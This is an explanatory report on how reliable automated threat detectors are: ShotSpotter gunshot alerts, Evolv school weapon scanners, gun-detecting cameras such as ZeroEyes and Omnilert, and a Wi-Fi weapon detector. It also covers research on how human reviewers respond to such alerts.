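The cities can't be ranked by these percentages, because each source counted something different. Boston's result looks better, with nearly 70% of alerts leading to dead ends. That figure comes from the title of a 2024 report by Julie Lee, cited in *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026).

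### What an unconfirmed alert means

Both sides sometimes treat an unconfirmed alert as if its cause were known. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then comptroller, said that false positives sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time. But that percentage combines unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. In the office's own audit, police had established that there was no shooting for only 5% of alerts. Precision in June 2023 was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was a real shot.

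There are good reasons why officers might find nothing after a real shooting. Revolvers don't eject casings, people sometimes pick casings up, and a single casing is hard to see in long grass at night. As long as officers never confirm a false alert, the relationship is simple:

share of alerts confirmed = precision × share of real shootings that officers can confirm

If ShotSpotter's precision in New York that June was 97%, officers confirmed only about 13% of the real shootings they went to. If they confirmed half, precision was about 26%. The dispute therefore depends on how often officers confirm a real shooting, and two of the studies contain some evidence on that.

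In St. Louis, police went back to search again after many gunshot alerts. In Dutchtown, a neighbourhood that received sensors in March 2025, they did this after almost every alert. The first response produced a crime report number for 57 of 605 incidents, and the follow-up searches produced 114 more. If each number belongs to a different incident, police eventually found evidence for 28% of incidents, three times as many as on the first visit. An audit based only on first visits, like those in Chicago and New York, could miss most of the evidence that a second search would find.

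Mares and colleagues also give a figure of 28% for the whole city, which is wrong because they add the 6% of incidents confirmed at the first response to the 22% of follow-up searches that found something. Police carried out those searches after only 16,729 of 68,010 alerts. Adding the counts instead gives 6,775 of 50,371 incidents, or about 13%. The higher rate is plausible only where police followed up nearly every alert, as in Dutchtown. Follow-up searches found evidence 33% of the time in the Ville but 8% of the time on the Southside.

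In Durham, the same officers searching the same streets confirmed twice as large a share of 911 calls as of alerts. Shootings with a victim are easier to confirm and people are more likely to report them, but even without those shootings, officers confirmed 28% of calls and 14% of alerts. If real gunfire was equally easy to confirm whether police learned of it from a call or an alert, at most about half of the alerts could have been real, even if every caller was right.

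That assumption may be unfair to ShotSpotter, because a caller can tell officers where to look, and a shot that nobody reported may have been a single round fired into the air on an empty street. The gap was smaller in other cities. In St. Louis, among incidents known from a single source, 4.2% of those reported by ShotSpotter had a crime report number, compared with 6.3% of those reported as shots fired. *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* found that alerts in Kansas City were 15% more likely than 911 calls to go unconfirmed. Most calls about gunfire go unconfirmed too, so a low confirmation rate is partly due to the difficulty of confirming gunfire and not only to the microphones.

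A precision between a quarter and a half would fit both the Dutchtown searches and the Durham comparison. This is a rough estimate from two cities, and its upper end depends on that doubtful assumption. Cook and Soliman say they cannot estimate how many of Durham's alerts were false.

### The 97% claim

SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy of 97%. *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, a page on its website, gives a false-positive rate of 0.5% across all customers over four years and attributes this figure to the firm Edgeworth Analytics. The page's title is a question about whether anyone has tested the system for false alerts, but the answer doesn't name a test.

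The accuracy figure depends on errors that police departments report to the company. An officer who searches a street corner and finds nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, so the department has no error to report, and the alert counts as correct even though nothing confirmed it. Critics who count every unconfirmed alert as false are also mistaken, because finding nothing doesn't prove that there was no gunfire.

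In June 2023, New York police classed 5% of alerts as unfounded, ten times the company's average false-positive rate. One month in one city might be unusual, and officers may have been wrong about some of those alerts. But unless New York was far worse than other cities, many alerts that police believed to be false never entered the company's figures.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), a computer science professor and two specialists in software verification, reviewed the company's methods and concluded that they did not support the 97% figure or an earlier false-positive rate of 0.41% with reasonable scientific rigour. They also criticized the lack of independent repetition and review. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, criticizes the company for largely skipping the validation tests and error analysis expected of a forensic method.

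### A test with known shots and known noises

A controlled test could settle much of this. Testers would fire guns at random times and places within the coverage area, set off fireworks, run nail guns, make engines backfire, and log each sound. The reviewers would handle these sounds along with their ordinary work, without knowing about the test. Testers could then calculate the system's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate for each type of noise. If about 300 firecrackers produced no alerts, testers could say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for similar firecrackers is below about 1%.

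The share of alerts that are actually gunfire on an ordinary night would still depend on how common each noise is. To measure that share, the testers would also need a random sample of real alerts and a much better way of checking them, such as street video and a thorough search in daylight.

Testers ran a partial controlled test of ShotSpotter in Redwood City, California, in June 1997. They fired blanks at 32 randomly chosen locations, and the system detected nearly 80% of the shots, according to *Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System*. The system then had eight sensors for about one square mile, so the result is weak evidence of how well today's version works.

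In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired 324 live rounds into a bullet trap from nine positions, using three handguns. Each single shot or three-shot burst counted as one incident. Calhoun and colleagues report that ShotSpotter detected all 162 incidents and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres of the firing position. This is strong evidence that the system can detect and locate outdoor gunfire under good conditions. But the wind was light, Pittsburgh had unusually many sensors, and the company knew about the test because its staff were there recording the firing positions.

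Neither report describes a trial with known noises. Without such a trial, a detector that labeled every loud bang a gunshot could have got the same perfect detection score in Pittsburgh. The company says it routinely tests its sensors with live fire before police start using them, so adding fireworks to those tests would be a fairly small change.

### New York's contract standard

New York's contract with the company has a similar gap. Since March 2022, it has required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and place it within 25 metres. The police department calculates the score like this:

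score = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives)

Missed shootings are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the software or a reviewer dismissed as some other noise. If the score falls below 90% in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

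Every published alert counts as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five false negatives, which gives a score of 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If the company had sent 165 more alerts that month, all of them false, officers would have made 165 pointless trips, but the score would have risen to 270 ÷ 300, or 90%, enough to meet the company's target.

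The formula also counts alerts as successes without requiring police to confirm them, but counts a shooting as missed only if police confirm it. If officers had confirmed 20% of Manhattan's alerts that February, the highest monthly share the auditors found anywhere in their sample, the system would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30. Its detection rate would then have been about 41%, not 78%.

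The contract score and the share of confirmed alerts can move in opposite directions. The auditors chose July 2022 for their sample because it had the lowest contract score of that fiscal year, yet it also had the highest share of confirmed alerts, at 20%. In the first half of 2023, every borough scored above 90%, while the share of confirmed alerts was between 8% and 13%. These figures don't show that the company sent more doubtful alerts to improve its score, because it had also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings had caused many of the misses.

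A missed shooting can cost the company money, while a false alert costs it nothing under the contract, so when a reviewer is unsure about a sound, publishing it is the safer choice for the company. But a police department that receives too many false alerts may cancel its subscription. Mares and colleagues think the system, if anything, sends too few alerts. In St. Louis it dismissed 168,554 sounds and sent 68,010 alerts, and some of the dismissed sounds matched the time and place of homicides.

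The New York police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance. It argued that ShotSpotter is valuable because it brings officers to possible shootings faster and with a better location. The department said it was open to a better standard, but that the auditors had not proposed one. In a letter responding to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) added that people who call 911 are usually indoors and often can't tell where a shot came from or how many there were. The auditors found that responses were 1 minute 38 seconds faster on average with ShotSpotter, although public data had suggested a difference of about five minutes. Faster responses help when somebody has been shot, but response times don't measure how often officers were sent to firecrackers.

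### Which cities still use it

The audits cover earlier years, and both the software and the cities using it have changed since. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that voters there backed a return to gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum. The city council then gave officials 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026) in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

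New York's auditors advised the police not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The police renewed it anyway, and in February 2025 the New York City Comptroller declined to register the renewal for procedural reasons. The new agreement added an optional fourth year that the original contract did not allow, and the police had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The comptroller said the audit's findings played no part in the decision. New York has kept the system, with a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, according to The Conversation.

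WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports that the council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to renew the ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million. The police had asked for a nine-month extension while they considered other vendors. During the debate, SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* argued that even a 12% casing recovery rate produces thousands of pieces of evidence from more than 24,000 alerts over three years. That is a good argument for sending someone to look for casings, but it doesn't raise the chance that any single alert is true, and that chance is what matters to an officer who meets a person on the street a few minutes after an alert.

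Phoenix voted 8 to 1 on December 2, 2026, to renew its gunshot detection contract for five years at up to $6.1 million. The city uses FireFLY, made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies, so the audits of ShotSpotter, a different system, don't measure its precision. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that an internal police evaluation found response times in the covered areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. A limited 2021 study by Arizona State University gave FireFLY "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation.

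## Weapon scanners and gun-detecting cameras in schools

The detectors that schools buy point to a particular student, whereas a gunshot alert gives police a place and a time. Scanners at the door respond to metal that a student may be hiding, and camera software detects guns held in view. Most alerts from both are false. Staff usually respond to a scanner alert by searching a bag. Camera alerts reach the police much less often, but when they do, armed officers may come to the school.

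No federal agency tracks how many schools use these systems, according to Blad's *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (2026). The scanner maker Evolv (2026) counts more than 1,500 school buildings among its customers, and Matthews reports more than 600 schools for Omnilert. In March 2026, lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island were considering bills to require weapon detection at the entrances of every public school.

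### How a scanner senses metal

Evolv's walk-through scanner, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), by a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Ordinary metal detectors rely on the same physics. An alternating current in a coil produces a changing magnetic field. When metal enters the field, small currents circulate inside the metal and create a second, weak field, which other coils measure. The strength and timing of this second field depend on the amount, shape and type of metal. Cloth, paper and skin hardly affect these measurements, so people can keep their coats on.

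A simple metal detector sounds an alarm when the signal is strong enough. Evolv's software is supposed to use the rest of the signal's pattern as well, so that it can ignore keys and flag a pistol. In its complaint against Evolv, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Federal Trade Commission called the difference from a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal and harmless metal can set it off. That describes the sensor fairly, but the software could still make the scanner more useful than a metal detector if it separated guns from other metal well enough, which only counts of alerts and missed weapons can show.

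School supplies are hard for a scanner to distinguish from weapons because it receives a signal that summarizes an object's metal rather than a picture of the object, and different objects can give similar signals. A ring binder has a long steel strip in its spine, a spiral notebook has a coil of wire, and a laptop has metal in its hinges, battery and casing. Any of these can contain about as much metal as a small weapon, in a piece of similar length. In a full backpack, the signals from several objects also overlap. Evolv's *Spartanburg School District Five Builds a Lasting Partnership* (2026) lists clutter, the sensitivity setting and the school's own rules among the things that change a school's alert rate.

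Education Week (2023) reported that Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina school district, made videos teaching students to hold out the objects that most often caused alarms. Students there now hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through the scanner, so that staff can see what triggered it. This probably avoids many bag searches, but the district loses part of what it paid for, since Evolv had advertised a scanner that people could walk through without taking anything out.

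### Sensitivity and the case against Evolv

The sensitivity setting works like the thresholds in the earlier examples. At a higher setting, the scanner flags signals that resemble a weapon less closely. Knives make the setting hard to choose because many contain less metal than a gun, so a setting that detects a small blade will also flag many harmless objects.

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, an Express scanner at one school failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, even a scanner that caught every weapon would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, so an alert would at most double the odds that a student was armed.

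In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives, and it told schools that the setting would also increase false alarms. It warned that the scanner would still miss some knives and that schools might need more staff, and it advised them to add conveyor belts and remove harmless items by hand. The FTC writes that Evolv introduced the setting "to reduce false positive rates", but this must be a mistake.

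In November 2024 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to file a complaint alleging that Evolv had deceived its customers. According to Ferguson, the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false positives reached as much as 50% at settings that could detect them more reliably. Evolv had also promoted a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as "fully independent". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

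A federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on December 5, 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the text in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. EFF describes the order more broadly, as a ban on any such claims. Evolv said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* that the FTC looked only at past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of the products. That is hard to reconcile with the allegation about guns and knives at average settings, although no court ruled on that allegation.

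The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, and five of the 65 districts that received the offer asked to do so. The low number of requests is weak evidence that the other 60 were satisfied. The offer excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, tried them for at least 30 days before buying, or added more after the first ones were in use, so it went mostly to smaller customers with less experience of the product. Districts that cancelled would also have received no refund of past payments and would have needed another way to screen students.

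### Counts from the subway and from schools

New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. So 4.3% of scans produced a false alert. If each knife set off a separate alert, about 9% of alerts involved a knife. Police declined to say whether any of the knives were illegal, and riders may carry some pocket knives, so the share of alerts that involved a real threat could be from 0 to 9%.

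Critics such as the Legal Aid Society called the trial a failure. The false alerts are evidence against the scanners, but the absence of guns is not, because if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The count also doesn't show how many knives the scanners missed.

Figures from schools are higher. After the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, the school tried Evolv scanners. Nashville Scene reported that 10% of students needed a second search and that these searches found no threats. At Byrnes High School in South Carolina, 9.3% of the people who passed through the scanners between 6 and 9 in the morning in the 2025–26 school year set off an alert. The school scans about 3,100 people a day, so staff deal with roughly 290 alerts each morning, or one every 37 seconds.

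Byrnes also has Evolv's X-ray machines for bags, which flagged around 5,000 (1.5%) of more than 336,000 bags between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of bags scanned is equivalent to one from every student on about 108 school days, so most students were evidently sending their bags through the X-ray machines. If they did so before walking through the scanner, the scanner flagged nearly one person in ten for what was in their pockets or hands. Evolv's announcement includes a survey in which 57% of students said they felt safer, but it gives no count of weapons found, so precision can't be calculated from these figures.

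The table applies the four rates to a school where 1,000 students arrive each day and staff search everyone who sets off an alert.

| Source of the rate | Share of people flagged | Searches a day | Searches in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 (false alerts only) | 4.3% | 43 | about 7,700 |
| Byrnes High School, 2025–26 | 9.3% | 93 | about 16,700 |
| Antioch High School trial, 2025 | 10% | 100 | 18,000 |
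| School in the FTC's complaint, after the 2022 stabbing | 50% | 500 | 90,000 |

Real scanners have therefore had false-alarm rates of about 5%, like the first hypothetical detector in the earlier example, or higher. None came close to the improved detector, which flagged 0.1% of harmless people. These rates can't be used to rank the scanners, because the settings, crowds and bag rules differed.

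### What happens at the door

When Express flags someone, a screen shows a picture of the person with a coloured box over the part of the body or bag where the scanner sensed the object. A guard or teacher takes the student aside and checks that spot, which schools call secondary screening. When the X-ray machine flags a bag, the belt stops, the machine's lights turn red and staff receive an image of the bag. Evolv (2026) suggests in a brochure that showing staff whom and where to search can help reduce bias. It may well do so, because staff have less say in whom to stop, but they still decide how thoroughly to search and how to treat a student who objects.

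If each search takes a minute, 100 searches take an hour and 40 minutes of staff time, nearly all of it in the rush before the first lesson. Some students will also be searched more often than others. A student who carries the same binder may set off the scanner every day, while a classmate with a plastic folder never does. After a few weeks, staff are likely to let the binder through without a search, which saves time but would also help anyone who hid a weapon behind it.

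Scanners have found real guns. By early November 2025, staff and police in Nashville's high schools had found five with the help of the new scanners, according to Hoodline's *Nashville High Schools Report Five Guns Detected with New AI Security System* (2025). The fifth was a stolen gun a 16-year-old had brought to James Lawson High School. NewsChannel 5's *Metro Nashville schools to install weapons detection systems in all middle schools* reports that an earlier alert at Antioch led to a stolen, loaded handgun in an 18-year-old's backpack. Nashville police arrested another student with a loaded handgun in March 2026. In Louisville, Kentucky, staff found a gun and a full magazine at Valley High School in September 2025 after a backpack set off an alert, according to school records published by WDRB.

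None of these districts published how many searches they made, but a cautious guess is possible for Nashville. If its high schools admitted a total of only 10,000 students a day, and one in ten set off an alert as in the Antioch trial, staff would have made 1,000 searches a day. Over 50 school days, that is 50,000 searches for five guns, or 10,000 per gun. The true number could be several times higher or lower. A school may accept even this low a precision, one in 10,000, because a search takes a minute and the guns were loaded or stolen.

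Some administrators told Education Week that scanners also deter students from bringing weapons. If so, the number of guns found understates the benefit. But that number could fall because students leave their guns at home, bring them in by another door or walk past a scanner that misses them. Alert counts can't distinguish between these explanations, though a survey of students or a comparison with similar schools could help.

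Staff mistakes can also let a gun past a good detector. In April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate in the thigh, which school police blamed on "human error". In 2025 a classmate opened a locked side door at the same school for a student with a gun, who then wounded four people. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant quoted by Blad, argues that, unlike airports, schools have no sealed area behind the checkpoint and do not screen people all day. He also says states that pay for scanners often leave districts to pay the people who run them.

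### How gun-detecting cameras work

Gun-detection software examines the still frames of a camera's video for regions that resemble a gun. Developers usually train it on large numbers of pictures of people holding guns. When part of a frame scores above a set threshold, the software cuts out the picture and sends it to the vendor, whose staff decide whether to pass it on.

Omnilert then notifies the school's security staff and sometimes designated police officers. The notification can include video, an enlarged picture of the object and the status of the alert. Matthews reports that Baltimore County budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, about $5.09 per student. Nashville pays $1.25 million a year for scanners in its high schools alone, and the scanners also need staff at the doors.

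ZeroEyes, a competitor that operates in 48 states, also has people check each picture. Its reviewers have military or police experience and work at the company's headquarters, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). Its alerts can go to the police within seconds.

The software can recognize a gun only if enough of it is visible, so it can't detect one in a pocket or a backpack. A visible gun covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide. If the view is 5 metres wide where a person stands, a 20-centimetre pistol covers about 77 pixels. Four times farther away, where the view is 20 metres wide, it covers about 19. A hand usually hides part of the gun, so the software may have only a dark smudge to analyze.

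ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years (*A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, 2025). This number is hard to interpret because it covers all the company's customers and the company gave no count of false alerts. A camera can also detect objects that schools aren't worried about, such as the police pistols and stage props in pictures that Omnilert's reviewers dismissed in Baltimore County.

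### A clarinet in Florida

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes alerted police to a suspected gunman at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to the police report, officers were told that a man in camouflage was in the building with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms but did not find the man or hear any disturbance.

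Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the image, the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet. The boy had dressed as a character from the film *Red One* for the school's Christmas dress-up day, and he said he hadn't realized how he was holding the instrument. Police took no further action.

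Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told The Washington Post that "we don't think we made an error, nor does the school". He said the image showed the student apparently aiming at a door and strongly resembled a person about to shoot. The superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the system had worked as intended. Ciullo agreed, and complained to WKMG that the school's letter to families had left out the costume, so people were joking about a system that couldn't recognize a clarinet.

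The costume makes the mistake easier to understand. Camouflage and a tactical vest made a gunman seem much more likely to someone at the company's headquarters. But students had come in costume that day, as anyone at the school could have explained, so the vest was much weaker evidence. Nobody at the school appears to have checked the picture before the lockdown began. A local reviewer would have had information that wasn't in the image, which makes that kind of second check far more useful than another review of the image alone.

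The officer also learned of the correction before he met the student. Two months earlier, officers had drawn their guns at Kenwood High School after a cancelled alert about a bag of snacks. In Oviedo, the whole school had been hiding from the student, but only one officer questioned him.

ZeroEyes had made a similar mistake in 2023, when a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown after the company wrongly reported a person with a rifle.

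### The gun the cameras missed at Antioch

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded two other students and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection software issued no alert before the shooting.

The district and the company, Omnilert, explain this differently. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a complaint that quotes a district spokesman as saying the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". In a later statement, published in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company*, Omnilert said the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part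 of the room. The same camera later raised alerts about the guns of responding police officers.

If the gunman was in the picture but too far away, the software missed a gun that a person might have seen. If he was outside the picture, no software could have detected the gun, and the problem was which cameras were used and where they pointed. The footage should show which happened. The alerts about police guns show that the system was running, but it might still have missed a smaller or more distant gun in a student's hand.

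Gun-detection software can detect only guns that appear in front of cameras running it. If a school ran the software on a quarter of its cameras, and a drawn gun were equally likely to appear in front of any camera, the system could detect at most 25% of the guns that came into view. A vendor's sensitivity figure from tests with a gun in front of the lens does not reflect this limit.

Omnilert also believes that the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he reached the cafeteria. In that case, even with the software on every camera in the building, the gun would have been visible only for moments before the first shot, and reviewers would have had to look at the image before anyone could respond. Omnilert had marketed the software as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired", which may be true even if the detection comes too late to prevent anything. In StateScoop, Chad Marlow of the American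 Civil Liberties Union made this objection to weapon detection in general and said that it also gives schools a false sense of security.

Antonyous Henin, who was shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on May 1, 2026. He accuses Omnilert of selling a defective product, misrepresenting it and failing to warn schools about its limits, and he accuses System Integrations of installing it negligently. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because it could succeed even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert would then have to show that it told the school how much the software's performance depended on distance, lighting and camera placement.

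Henin's lawyers also point out that after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. A court might bar them from using these changes to prove fault, because courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements so that companies are not punished for making them. No court had ruled on the allegations by November 2026.

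Nashville kept Omnilert and put it on more cameras. It also bought scanners through System Integrations for its high schools and later its middle schools. If Omnilert is right that the gun at Antioch was hidden, scanners are better suited to that case because they are designed to find guns in bags. But they could have detected the gun only if the student had come in through a staffed entrance.

### A Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

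Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a third approach, a system called Wi-AI made by the Carnegie Mellon University spin-off CurvePoint. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry reflect and distort Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for distortions it associates with a weapon. When the software finds one, it can have a camera photograph the person and then notify administrators and school police by text or email. In principle, the system can detect a hidden gun anywhere the sensors reach, including one that a student takes from a locker after the morning checks.

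When the school installed the system, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* that it was 95% accurate, with a false-positive rate of about 4%, and called these "great numbers". If 1,000 students each pass a sensor once, a 4% rate produces about 40 false alerts. The sensors also collect data inside the building, so students may pass them several times a day, and each pass could trigger another false alert. An administrator who receives text alerts about students walking to class would find them much harder to check than a guard at a door, who can look in each student's bag.

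The system didn't reach even those figures at Hempfield. It kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Smith replied that Hempfield was a test site, not a working installation, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The district will get its money back and is open to another trial.

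These are largely the same objects that set off Evolv's scanners, although the physics is different. Radio waves at Wi-Fi frequencies bounce off metal, so a steel bottle produces a strong signal here too. More training may not fix this easily, because students walking into a school provide plenty of examples of binders but hardly any of guns. The developer has to get examples of guns some other way, probably by staging them.

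Hempfield tested the detector while keeping its existing walk-through gates, and dropped it when the results were poor. A school that had relied on CurvePoint's 95% figure without testing the detector itself would have discovered the same problem through real alerts.

### Bag searches and armed responses

A bag search counts as a coercive response if a school resource officer does it, but not if a teacher does, even if the student has little choice. Police ran the scanners in the New York subway, so every false alert there could lead to a search by an officer.

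Baltimore County's figures allow a rough comparison between cameras and scanners. If the district's "thousands" of alerts over two years came to 5,000, fewer than 50 (under 1%) required a call to the police. The monitoring budget implies about 110,000 students, so there would be less than one required call per 1,000 students every four years. A school with scanners like those at Byrnes would make about 67,000 bag searches over four years. The police response at Kenwood doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because it followed an alert that required no call.

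| | Walk-through scanner | Gun-detecting camera |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Metal, visible or hidden | A visible object shaped like a gun |
| Who can check it directly | Staff standing next to the student | Often nobody nearby |
| Usual result of a false alert | A bag search | A reviewer dismisses the picture |
| Worst documented result in these cases | Hundreds of searches a day | A lockdown, or students handcuffed at gunpoint |
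| Estimated frequency per 1,000 students | 40 to 100 searches a day | Less than one required police call in four years |

The difference comes partly from what staff can do about a doubtful alert. At the door, the student is standing next to an adult, and staff can settle the matter by opening the bag. On camera, the student may be walking away down a corridor, and staff have only the image that the software misread. Police who believe a camera alert also have good reason to come quickly and armed, because it indicates a gun in someone's hand, whereas a scanner alert indicates only metal in a backpack.

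For that reason, vendors and schools argue for sending police even when it is unclear whether someone has a gun. School officials want to receive an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt", Alaimo told The Washington Post, and a missed gunman could kill many people. But false alerts from scanners and cameras have very different consequences. If staff at a door search bags whenever there is a 5% chance of a gun, they make 19 needless searches for every gun they find. A camera company following the same rule would send police to confront 19 harmless people for every one with a gun.

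## How human reviewers judge a machine's alert

A human check makes alerts more reliable only if the reviewer forwards true alerts more often than false ones. A reviewer who forwards every picture only adds delay. One who dismisses half of them at random leaves precision unchanged and misses half of the real guns. The hypothetical reviewer in the earlier arithmetic correctly judged 95% of flagged pictures. Real reviewers can fall short of that because they misread a picture, or because they have reasons to forward or dismiss it regardless of what it shows.

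### Why reviewers forward too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If this bias is strong, reviewers will forward pictures they would have dismissed without the software's flag. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish acting on a wrong recommendation from overlooking a problem because the machine didn't report it. A vendor's reviewer mostly risks acting on a wrong flag, because the reviewer sees only flagged pictures. In earlier research they cite, people relied on machines more under time pressure and less when they had to answer for their decisions.

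The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms that have often been false. It predicts that reviewers who see hundreds of snack bags flagged as guns will start to dismiss flags too readily, including some that show a real gun.

Unequal blame pushes the other way. A reviewer who forwards a picture of a snack bag has usually just wasted somebody's time, but one who dismisses a picture of a gun before a shooting could lose a career. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost to themselves as low as possible should forward a picture when:

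probability of a gun > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed gun)

If missing a gun would be 99 times as bad for the reviewer as forwarding a false alert, the reviewer should forward any picture with more than a 1% chance of showing a gun. Being stopped by police also harms the student, but that harm isn't part of this calculation unless the reviewer's employer makes it count.

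Automation bias and unequal blame both lead reviewers to forward too many alerts, but they need different remedies. Better training might help a reviewer with automation bias, who believes that the picture shows a gun. More practice with pictures would not change the decision of a reviewer who thinks the object is probably a bag but forwards the alert for fear of blame. Asking reviewers to record how likely they think it is that the picture shows a gun would help to tell the two problems apart.

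### Missing what seldom appears

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

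When targets are rare, people searching for them miss more of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that this happens mainly because searchers demand more evidence before reporting a target, not because they lose the ability to recognize one.

Feedback seems to strongly affect how people judge rare targets. When targets are rare, someone who learns the right answer after every picture keeps hearing that "nothing there" was correct, and becomes stricter about what counts as a target. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rare targets made people stricter only if they received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became less strict as real examples became rarer, accepting more doubtful ones.

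Reviewers of gunshot alerts seldom get reliable feedback, because police usually can't establish what made the noise. We therefore can't tell from the rarity of gunfire whether these reviewers will become stricter or more lenient over time. Reviewers of camera images can more easily find out what an object was. They often see real guns on police officers' belts, but they almost never see a gun that calls for a response.

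Misleading feedback can also change how much evidence reviewers need before they report a threat. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. People who review gun alerts may get similarly skewed feedback, because a missed gun makes the national news, whereas most false alerts end with a staff member closing a notification.

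### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms went off around them. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. The rest answered either nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

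Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random three quarters of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

People respond differently to an alarm when they can check whether it is right. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the student. In the first experiment, the students couldn't check the alarm, and 16 of the 35 whose alarm was right half of the time or less ended up ignoring more than 90% of its alerts.

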